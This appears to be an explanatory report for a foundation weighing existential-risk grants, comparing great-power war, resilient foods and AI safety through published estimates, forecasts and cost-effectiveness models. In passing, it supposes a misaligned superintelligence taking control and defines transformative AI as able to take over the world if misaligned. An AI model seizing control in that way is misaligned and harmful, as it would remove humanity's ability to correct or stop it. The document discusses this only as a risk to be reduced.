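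Tension also makes accidents more dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American spy plane made a navigation error and flew into Soviet airspace. The Soviet Union sent fighters to intercept the plane, and the United States sent nuclear-armed fighters to protect it. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. Without the crisis, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to suspect an attack.

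But tension could also reduce some risks. Countries that distrust each other tend to adopt different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare suggests Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had responded as the United States did. Frightened governments may also invest more in defences, some of which would help against accidents as well as attacks.

The examples of harm are more concrete, so tension probably raises existential risk on balance. We can't tell by how much, because nobody knows what would have happened in a calmer world. Tension also doesn't always prevent agreement, since the treaty banning biological weapons was negotiated during the Cold War.

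The missing pathway could be large. Excluding great-power war, Ord's figures imply about 15 percentage points of existential risk. If calmer relations would cut that risk by a twentieth, tension contributes 0.75 points, which is half of the 1.5% midpoint of Clare's 1–2% range. If they would raise it by a twentieth instead, 0.75 points should be subtracted from the estimate.

This matters for the foundation's climate proposal. To rank climate work by its effect on international relations, the foundation would need to know how much warming increases tension and how much tension increases existential risk. Clare spent months on the second question and decided not to guess at an answer.

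### Objections from scholars

Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They pointed out that its arrows run only one way, from tension to weapons to catastrophe, although new weapons can also make countries more or less afraid of each other. In the example above, if inventing new weapons raised the chance of war to 50%, the total risk would rise from 1.3% to 1.7%. If the weapons scared leaders into caution, the total risk would fall.

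The academics also said the model leaves out some important actors. A small, hostile state might develop weapons of mass destruction, or a regional quarrel might draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Clare accepts that the model lacks feedback. He left out smaller countries mainly to keep the project manageable, and because he thinks most of the risk comes from the great powers. That is hard to reconcile with his model, in which nearly all the risk comes from future weapons. If those weapons are cheap, a country with a small army and good laboratories could be as dangerous as a great power.

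### Whether major war has become rarer

Great powers have fought about two major wars per century over the past five centuries. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, considers whether that rate still applies. If the chance has stayed at 2% a year, the probability of avoiding such a war from 1945 to 2022 was 0.98^77, or 21%. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that the long peace could therefore be luck. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the world has become more peaceful for lasting reasons.

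Clare began by giving Braumoeller's view a 65% chance of being right and Pinker's 35%. For Pinker's view, he assumed that the yearly risk had fallen by 80%, to 0.4%, which makes 77 years of peace 73% likely. That is about three and a half times as likely as on Braumoeller's view, so updating on the peace lowers the credence in Braumoeller's view to 35% and raises the credence in Pinker's to 65%. Weighting the two views by these credences gives a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. Starting instead with 80% confidence in Braumoeller's view gives 55%, and starting with 40% gives 35%.

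The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. Clare notes that soldiers from rival great powers last fought each other in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. If the risk of war were a constant 2% a year, the chance of peace since then would be 25%. The 45% forecast also differs from the 35% he had published twelve days earlier, though both fall within the range his method gives.

Each explanation for a lasting peace has an exception or a gap. Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, but India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had them. Countries that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting, yet world trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Democracies almost never fight each other, but this can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, since the Soviet Union was not a democracy.

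Braumoeller's data also have a flaw that could hide a real decline in war. The usual database begins in 1816 and at first includes only 23 states, nearly all of them European, because a state needed diplomats in both Britain and France to qualify. Europe was unusually peaceful at the time, so comparing these states with the whole world after 1945 makes the early nineteenth century look calmer than it was.

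How deadly a war might become is even less certain. The median war in the same database killed 8,000 soldiers, but a few enormous ones raise the average to 334,000. Braumoeller fitted a curve to these deaths, and extending it implies that any new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) explains that Clare had combined this kind of figure with the expected number of wars to estimate a just under 1% chance that a war causes extinction this century.

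That extends the curve to a war with more than 400 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. Armies would have to keep fighting when hardly anyone was left to supply them, and Clare himself found it hard to imagine how a war could reach every farmer in Australia. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1%, and the chance of any direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%.

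### Newer forecasts and events

In the later article for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. This means a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so most such wars would be far smaller than a world war. The article also reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions:

| Event | Metaculus forecast, 2023 |
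|---|---|
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | 17% |
| War between China and India before 2035 | 19% |
| War between the United States and Russia before 2050 | 20% |
| World war with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 20% |

The estimate of existential risk this century is now much wider, at 0.05–2%. The low end comes from assuming that conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and other future weapons each add 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%. The high end starts from Braumoeller's curve, which gives a 1.5% chance of extinction over 50 wars. Clare thought that was too high and reduced it to 1%. He then doubled both figures to allow for wars that do lasting damage without killing everyone.

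The low end of this range conflicts sharply with the 2022 model, in which future weapons accounted for nearly all of a 1–2% risk. At the low end, AI and other future weapons together account for a risk of only 0.01%, at least a hundred times less. Clare gave them the same figure as nuclear weapons because he had no better estimate. Like the earlier model, the range also leaves out the effect of tension on other risks.

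Events since 2020 have mostly been bad. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he thought it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would go to war with each other in the 2020s. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Ord expects stockpiles to grow. He had kept his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war fairly low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how existing arsenals could cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason. He concludes that "nuclear risk is up", but doesn't give a new number.

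Competition over AI could raise the risk further. If one government feared that a rival would soon have AI capable of finding and disabling its nuclear weapons, it might attack while it still could. 80,000 Hours cites US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China as evidence that AI has become a source of tension between the two countries.

### Whether donors can make war less likely

Great-power war is much less neglected than AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that 250,000 people in the US government and 10,000 in universities and think tanks work on related issues, and that 5% of this effort goes to the most important parts of the problem. That is equivalent to about 13,000 people, and including other countries could double or triple the total. An older estimate put the number of people working on existential risk from AI at about 400.

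Experts also disagree about how to prevent war, including when threats deter an enemy and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Some think nuclear weapons make large wars less likely but small ones more likely, because leaders expect both sides to stop before a small war grows. A donor who helped reduce arsenals might therefore make the worst possible war less deadly but more likely.

Clare's best guess is that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given proportion is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same proportion. But preventing war would reduce all five of the dangers that make up his lower estimate. If those dangers were equally large and depended entirely on war, effort spent on preventing war would do at most half as much good as the same effort spent on one of them.

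Ord's figures make the comparison less favourable to work on war. He attributes a risk of 1 in 60 to great-power war and 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics. If the risk from war is also ten times harder to reduce, work on it does a twentieth as much good as the same effort on pandemics. It does a sixtieth as much good as work on AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10, assuming that AI risk is as tractable as pandemic risk.

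These are averages for a very broad problem, and some parts of it are short of money. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, but Ord reports that it has withdrawn and that nuclear experts have had to leave the field. Some cheap work has helped in the past. The economist Thomas Schelling's research encouraged Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and unofficial meetings between Americans and Soviets contributed to a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

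If the foundation spent its $10 million on work like this and reduced great-power war's contribution to existential risk by one part in 10,000, total existential risk would fall by 1 in 600,000 on Ord's figures. That is more than 500 times the average reduction from spending the same amount on NASA's asteroid telescope. AI safety work would achieve the same reduction by removing one part in 60,000 of the risk from AI. Nobody has measured what $10 million would achieve in either field.

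## Resilient foods compared with AI safety: a cost-effectiveness model

A foundation can lower the existential risk from nuclear war without making war less likely. Most of the world's people would probably survive the explosions in even a very large war, and the future of civilisation would then depend partly on whether they could eat. David Denkenberger, a researcher at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, and three colleagues compared work on feeding survivors with work on AI safety, and concluded that an additional dollar would do far more good if spent on food than on AI safety.

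### Why resilience helps against several hazards

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide any extinction into three stages. A catastrophe starts, it grows until it does severe damage worldwide, and then it kills the survivors or prevents them from ever recovering. People can stop it by prevention at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third. Extinction happens only if all three defences fail, so the probabilities multiply:

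chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then finishes off the survivors

If the three chances are 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of them, whether from 20% to 10% or from 5% to 2.5%, halves the chance of extinction. A funder should therefore look for the stage where halving the probability is cheapest, which will often be one that few people have worked on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending significantly on all three stages.

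Different catastrophes can share a last stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this century there is a 4% chance that a nuclear war blocks the sun and a 1% chance that a volcanic eruption does. If civilisation has a 2% chance of never recovering in either case, the total risk is 0.1%. Halving the chance of such a war would lower it to 0.06%. Halving the chance of non-recovery would lower it to 0.05%, and would also help if something unforeseen blocked the sun.

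Food stores and farming plans would do little against a misaligned superintelligence that had already taken control, so nearly all defences against AI have to work at the earlier stages.

Context risks and other risk factors might do harm at any of the three stages. Distrust between governments could weaken prevention and response, and damaged farmland could weaken resilience.

### Food without much sunlight

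In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) explain that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for 5–10 years. The world stores about half a year's food. They cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die if the sun stayed blocked for five years. The estimate assumes that countries would keep trading, but that nobody would migrate, send aid or fight over what was left.

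Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive and slow. If governments bought the food quickly, they would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms can grow on dead plant matter, some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and factories can convert plant fibre into sugar. Seaweed tolerates dim light and cold, and simple greenhouses in the tropics could use whatever sunlight remained. In theory, these foods could provide everyone's calories several times over. The difficulty is producing enough of them before stored food runs out, so much of the proposed work is pilot projects and government planning.

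The same preparation might help in smaller crises, which Denkenberger and colleagues model as a sudden 10% fall in world food production. A crop disease, a war between India and Pakistan or bad weather on several continents could cause such a fall. They cite a British government estimate that the chance of extreme weather on multiple continents is about 1% a year and will rise during this century. Resilient foods could therefore reduce some of the harm from climate change, including food shortages that might lead to conflict, even if emissions didn't fall.

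### Two models with very different inputs

The model has one part for resilient foods and one for AI safety. Each estimates how much of humanity's future value an extra dollar would save. Few of the inputs are known precisely, so Denkenberger and colleagues give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times.

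They ran two versions. The survey version combines Denkenberger's own inputs with answers from researchers who study global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the three-stage account, chose the inputs for the expert version. The main ranges for food, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, are:

| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
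| Years for which the work stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale US–Russia nuclear war | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 1–8% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's future lost in the war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share lost in the 10% shortfall | 0.03–40% | 0.001–0.1% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that the work prevents | 3–90% | 10–50% |

Losing 7% of humanity's future could mean a 7% chance that civilisation never recovers, or a certainty that the future will be 7% less valuable. An earlier version of the model counted only collapse without recovery. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* describes how Denkenberger later added other possible harms, such as a traumatised world turning totalitarian or building worse values into advanced AI.

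The survey version bases its initial estimate of the chance of war on a study of how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to attack by mistake. Denkenberger and colleagues express that estimate as a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. Its average is a ÷ (a + b), and each year without a war adds 1 to b. They begin with a = 0.61 and b = 30.19, for an average of 2% a year. The 47 years without such a war from 1975 to 2022 raise b to 77.19 and lower the average to about 0.8%.

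They then assume that peace continues and lower the estimate further for each future year, so the average over the whole period is about 0.6%. This figure is too low because it leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China. The estimate also falls regardless of events, so a year in which two governments came close to war would lower it as much as a quiet year.

The model also allows for moral hazard: leaders may take less care to avoid a nuclear war, or keep more weapons, if they expect people to be fed afterwards. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he cut the Soviet arsenal. Even so, the survey version subtracts only about 4% for this from the benefits of preparing for nuclear war, and the expert version about 0.4%.

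### The calculation by hand

The expert version is easier to work through, because the 10% shortfalls hardly affect it. Using the average value of each input, the calculation for food is:

1. A 0.5% yearly chance of war over 75 years gives 0.375 expected wars.
2. Each war would cost 7% of humanity's future, so the expected loss is 2.6%.
3. Research and planning would prevent 20% of that loss, or about 0.52 percentage points.
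4. The work costs $40 million, so each $10 million saves 0.13 points on average, or about 1 part in 760 of humanity's future.

For AI safety, it is:

1. One estimate of the loss from AI multiplies a total existential risk of 16% by AI's share of 26%, which gives 4.2%. Another puts the loss directly at 8%. Giving the first twice as much weight produces 5.4%.
2. Doubling the work of 500 researchers would prevent 3% of this loss. That is 0.16 points, or 0.00033 points per added researcher.
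3. The first extra researcher does 1.4 times as much good as the average one. Some will also draw other people into the field, which multiplies the effect by 2.3.
4. A researcher costs $6 million over a career, so $10 million saves about 0.0018 points, or 1 part in 57,000.

In the hand calculation, resilient foods are about 75 times more cost-effective than AI safety, but the published ratio for the same comparison is 10. Part of the difference is because the simulation averages the results of many runs instead of averaging the inputs first. In runs with very few AI safety researchers, each additional researcher is extremely valuable, which raises the average for AI. That effect seems too small to explain the whole gap, so the hand calculation shows how the model works but doesn't reproduce its result.

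### Why the smaller field can win

The published results give the ratio of the two average benefits per dollar, and the share of runs in which food did better:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times AI safety (98% of runs) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
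| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The abstract of the preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, has slightly higher percentages: 99% for the next dollar and 86% for the 100-millionth in the survey version, and 99% and 95% in the expert version.

Early spending on resilient foods is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of cumulative spending brings the same benefit. By 2022 the world had spent under $1 million on preparing resilient foods for catastrophes, while Denkenberger and colleagues expected AI safety to receive $3 billion. In the hand calculation, doubling the AI safety effort saves 0.16 points of humanity's future. Going from $1 million to $40 million on food takes 5.3 doublings, each saving about 0.1 points. A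 doubling saves more for AI safety, but it costs about $3 billion, while the first doubling for food costs $1 million.

This advantage shrinks quickly as the field receives more money. The foundation's $10 million would achieve about 65% of what the whole programme could if the field had already received $1 million, but only 11% if it had received $20 million.

Denkenberger and colleagues still describe AI as the more important problem. The expert version supports this, with an expected loss of 5.4% from AI and 2.6% from nuclear war. The survey version's averages imply the reverse, with losses of about 5% from war over just 20 years and nearly 8% from 10% food shortfalls. Anyone who thinks AI is clearly the greater danger therefore has reason to doubt the survey version's inputs.

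### How much depends on the damage from war

The survey version puts the share of humanity's future lost in a nuclear war anywhere from 1% to 90%. Preparing for that war is 90 times as valuable at the top of this range as at the bottom. Across Sandberg's range of 5–10%, the value only doubles, but nobody has evidence that could justify such a precise estimate. His narrower ranges are also why the expert version has higher percentages for the 100-millionth dollar. Its 93% mainly reflects one person's confidence in his own guesses, so it isn't stronger support than the survey version's 84%.

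Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by setting the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They had to change three inputs at once in the survey version, and five in the expert version, before AI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on resilient foods. This test is useful only if the true values lie within those ranges.

Ord's estimates suggest that they may not. His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is about 0.001% a year, while the expert version's averages imply a loss of 0.035% a year, 35 times as much. With Ord's figure for nuclear war and his 10% for AI, resilient foods' 75-fold advantage in the hand calculation almost disappears. The same two changes to the published average ratio of 10 would make AI safety about six times as cost-effective as resilient foods, although the next dollar spent on food would still do roughly as much good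 as one spent on AI safety.

Ord's figure isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out indirect effects. In a discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. If so, 0.001% a year is too low. But Hilton counted indirect effects, and his total was still only about 1 in 900.

Another reason for doubt is Clare's estimate that even a large nuclear exchange would have only a 5% chance of causing severe nuclear winter. The survey asked about the long-term harm from war whether or not the sun was blocked, so the answers should already allow for wars that produce little smoke. On average, respondents expected food research to prevent 30% of that harm, but a respondent who agreed with Clare could hardly expect it to prevent so much.

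Marie Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities made a much less favourable estimate for a related project. In *Speedrun: Demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food production*, she puts the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at very roughly $260 million, or $2.6 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. This is close to the 2022 model's median for AI safety, which was about $2.5 million. Buhl's 70% range runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per 0.01 percentage points, and she places little weight on the estimate.

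The case is less speculative for a funder who counts only people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of $0.20–400 per expected life saved by preparing for 10% food shortfalls, compared with $16–12,000 for AI safety. These figures don't depend on guesses about how a war would affect the distant future, though the food estimate comes from Denkenberger's earlier work and assumes the same low cost of preparation.

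### What the evaluators thought

Three of the four authors work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods and could gain funding if people accept the result. They sent their survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies, two from the paper's co-authors. The authors acknowledge these sources of bias.

The Unjournal, a project that publishes open evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess the paper. Their overall ratings out of 100 were 40, 80 and 65, but all three gave it at least 80 for its relevance to global priorities.

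Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest overall rating. He thought Denkenberger and colleagues should have compared each programme with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food can look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and even if both programmes did harm, one would still rank above the other. He also pointed out that the expert version is effectively a survey of one person, Sandberg, who is also an author, so its agreement with the survey version adds little support. The authors replied that they had not shown Sandberg the survey version's inputs.

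Bates's most damaging objection concerns the cost. He called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million of research could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. That figure seems to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and obtaining the raw materials, and it assumes that transport would still work after the war. The researchers agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were ten times higher, the average benefit per dollar would be a tenth as large, which alone would reduce the expert version's ratio of 10 for the whole programme to 1.

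He also doubted that the first dollars do the most good. If resilient foods are useful only once they are fully developed, early spending achieves nothing until the work is finished. The authors answered that early research, planning and pilot projects are separate steps, some of them cheap. This is persuasive for planning, since a government benefits from just knowing which foods to try, but less so for a factory process that has never worked at scale.

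Anca Hanea, who specialises in decisions under uncertainty, gave the highest rating but found several choices unexplained. She questioned the assumption that the food and AI parts of the model are independent. The authors accepted that the two parts would interact, for example if a war destroyed computer chip factories, but said that modelling this was beyond the paper's scope. A long delay in AI development could change both the risk from AI and the time available to reduce it.

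Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, didn't feel qualified to judge the statistics. He worried that policymakers would read "84%" as the result of an experiment, when it summarises many layers of opinion. He also wanted more discussion of wasteful spending elsewhere, since a society that cut it could afford both resilient foods and AI safety.

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone. The authors replied that they had never aimed for that. They chose AI safety for the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to show that resilient foods deserved more investment too.

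### When the electricity fails

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, applies the same method to a different kind of disaster. A severe solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere could shut down electrical grids, and a bad enough pandemic could keep essential workers at home. Crops would still get sunlight, but farms depend on industry for fertiliser and transport.

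The proposal is to spend about $30 million on plans, tested instructions for farming without machines, and a backup radio network. The network would cost about $5 million and have ten large transmitters and 4,000 receivers, enough for 80% of the world's people to reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles.

The two versions of this model disagree much more. In one, based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference, the last dollar spent on the programme is more cost-effective than AI safety in 88% of runs. In Sandberg's version, this is true in only about 50% of runs. In both, the figure for the next dollar is about 99%. The published version (2021) gives the same 50–88% range for the last dollar and likewise shows early spending doing more good.

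Sandberg's version also shows why these percentages can mislead. The average dollar spent on preparing for the loss of industry does more good than the average dollar spent on AI safety in 76% of runs, yet its mean benefit is only a fifth as large. This can happen when AI safety usually achieves little but occasionally achieves a great deal. Suppose resilient foods always do 2 units of good per dollar, while AI safety does 1 unit in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Resilient foods do more good in 90% of runs, but AI safety does 10.9 units per dollar on average. In such a case, a funder who wants to minimize total risk should choose AI safety.

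The study also indicates that resilience measures for one disaster may not help in another. Bacteria grown on natural gas could feed people under a dark sky but would be little use without working factories, so preparing for both disasters takes partly different plans. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, likewise finds that nowhere is resilient to all of them. Producing enough food locally helps against many hazards, but some protections conflict with others.

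Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that AI safety should receive more money in total than preparing for the loss of industry, even though they would give the next dollar to preparation, the smaller field.

### How the comparison has changed since 2022

Denkenberger later accepted online that the paper's figures for the next dollar spent are out of date, because ALLFED has spent more money since publication. He still thinks that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on resilience compares about as well with AI safety as it did in 2021, because several changes have roughly offset one another.

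Many people now expect advanced AI sooner. If it arrives, it may destroy humanity or make nuclear winter much easier to survive, so food research done today would be useful for fewer years. But the world will probably spend far more on AI safety than the $3 billion in the model, which makes each extra dollar there less valuable. Denkenberger also thinks that the war in Ukraine and the destabilising effects of AI have raised the yearly risk of nuclear war.

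Under logarithmic returns, the first two changes would cancel exactly if the useful life of food research fell to a quarter of the original assumption and expected spending on AI safety rose from $3 billion to $12 billion. But the model put the loss from AI at only about 5%, while the mean answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18.3%. Using the survey figure would make AI safety more than three times as valuable, and the yearly risk of nuclear war would have to more than triple to offset that.

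ALLFED is now concentrating on cheaper pilot projects, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions. The foundation could learn from these trials how quickly people could produce the food and at what price, but not how much of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy.

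## Timing: whether slow work can pay off before a fast threat arrives

Research on resilient foods becomes less useful if advanced AI arrives soon, and climate work is affected even more. Torres argued that a world under environmental strain would build superintelligence less safely. But if superintelligence arrives before a foundation's climate spending has had any effect, that spending can't make its arrival safer.

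### Risks that last and risks that come once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways in which danger can depend on time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as the danger of being in a particular condition, and a step risk as the danger of moving into a new one. Asteroids are a state risk. One is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The arrival of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, since the danger begins only when the transition does.

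A state risk lasts as long as the condition that causes it. At 0.1% a year, it adds up to 1% over ten years and 4.9% over fifty, so it is better to end it early. Postponing a step, meaning a one-time transition, by ten years makes it safer only if something improves in the meantime.

An EA Forum post argues that most existential risk comes from step risks, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. This doesn't quite follow, since nuclear war is human-made but isn't a step risk; the danger lasts as long as the arsenals do. But the conclusion holds on Ord's figures, because he puts the risk from AI, which is a step risk, at 1 in 10, more than half of his total of 1 in 6.

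Climate change could worsen the risks from both war and superintelligence. If a hotter climate makes war more likely, it does so every year it lasts. But its effect on the risk from superintelligence depends on how strained the world is while people are building and deploying superintelligent systems.

### Early work and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers when a given amount of work does the most good. One reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that policy mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the research anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

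Other work is better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord guessed that an hour spent on building a movement might lead to a hundred extra hours of work later. Some research must also go through many stages in order, so it needs to start early. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered.

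He advised spending the following decade mostly on direction and capacity, then turning to specific risks. He relied on a survey in which AI experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers gave 2050. That decade is over, and many forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner, so his argument supports direct work on AI more strongly than it did in 2014.

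Emissions cuts fit this scheme awkwardly. Nearsightedness is a minor problem, because people already know that burning less coal will help. But the work has a long sequence of stages: building new power stations, lowering emissions, slowing the warming and finally improving people's lives.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, partly because they are predicting different things. The earliest milestone is the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

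The forecasting website Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, which must pass several language and exam tests and play an old video game. It has another on a stricter standard that includes assembling a model car. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

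| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
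| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so its overall forecast is later than those dates suggest. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives this century was 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again, moving them slightly earlier. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates will be later if governments or companies slow it down. One of the three forecasters thought the project's model was too confident and lowered its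 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

Ord's milestone is the most useful for ranking context work against AI safety, because he chose it as the deadline for making AI safe. An automated coder might arrive years before any system could take over the world, though it could also bring such a system sooner by speeding up AI research.

The median forecast alone is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, was very uncertain in March about when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years. Ord thinks nobody should be confident in a narrow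 range when informed people disagree this much.

### How much emissions cuts could change by then

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions slows further warming but doesn't reverse the warming that has already happened. The world emits about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Suppose that it would otherwise continue at that rate, but instead cuts emissions in a straight line to zero over the 25 years from 2026. At 7°C of warming for every 3 trillion tonnes burned, as before, the cuts would make the world cooler than it would have been by:

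| Year | Warming avoided |
|---|---|
| 2038 | 0.07°C |
| 2050 | 0.3°C |
| 2100 | 1.6°C |

By Ord's median date for transformative AI, even a worldwide programme on this scale would have lowered the temperature by less than it commonly varies from year to year. Cutting methane works faster because methane breaks down in about a decade, while cutting coal can work more slowly at first because coal smoke contains particles that reflect sunlight.

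The effect on society takes longer still, because cooler weather has to improve harvests and reduce unrest before governments can give more attention to AI. But some benefits don't depend on temperature. A country that replaces imported oil with solar power has less reason to fight over oil as soon as the panels are running. Sea walls and food reserves can also protect people within years, whatever happens to emissions.

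### The calm and strained worlds again

In the worked example of Ord's method, strain raised superintelligence risk from 8% to 12% and pandemic risk from 2% to 4%, so lowering the chance of strain by one percentage point reduced total risk by 0.0568 percentage points.

Now suppose superintelligence arrives before the work on strain takes effect. A strained world then faces the full 12% risk, leaving an 88% chance of survival. If the strain later lifts, the survivors' risk from pandemics falls from 4% to 2%, so existential risk falls by 0.88 × 2, or 1.76 percentage points. Reducing the chance of strain by one point therefore lowers existential risk by only about 0.018 percentage points, less than a third of the original figure. This assumes that all the pandemic risk comes after superintelligence. If some came earlier, the benefit would be smaller.

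Nobody knows which will come first, so a funder should average the two results:

| Chance that the work takes effect before superintelligence | Value of one point less strain (hundredths of a point) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 0% | 1.8 |

Timing can change where the foundation should send its $10 million. In the original example, a gift that lowered the chance of strain by two percentage points reduced existential risk by 11.4 hundredths of a point, while one that cut the risk from superintelligence by 1% of its value reduced it by 9.7 hundredths. If superintelligence arrives before the work on strain takes effect, the first gift's reduction falls to 3.5 hundredths. The two gifts are equally good when the work on strain has a 79% chance of taking effect in time. On Ord's forecast, a project has that good a chance only if it takes effect within about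 five years.

Forecasts that put AGI later strengthen the case for slow work, but not necessarily by enough. If there is a 60% chance that AGI comes after 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies, a project that takes effect in 2050 has a 60% chance of being in time, which is still short of the 79% it needs. If the transition is certain to come after the work on strain has taken effect, that work ranks first again. Its lead may also be much bigger than before, because nearsightedness makes AI safety research less useful when it is done decades too early. If that research were worth a tenth as much, the same gift would cut the risk from superintelligence by only 0.1% of its value, and total risk by about one hundredth of a percentage point.

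The example assumes that AI safety research pays off in time, but it can also come too late. A method for aligning superintelligence is useless if researchers find it after it is needed, whereas work on strain that came too late would still keep nearly a third of its value.

A project can be worth doing even if it takes years to produce results. Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at 1 in 5, which reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members, which shows how valuable slow growth can be if there is time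 for it.

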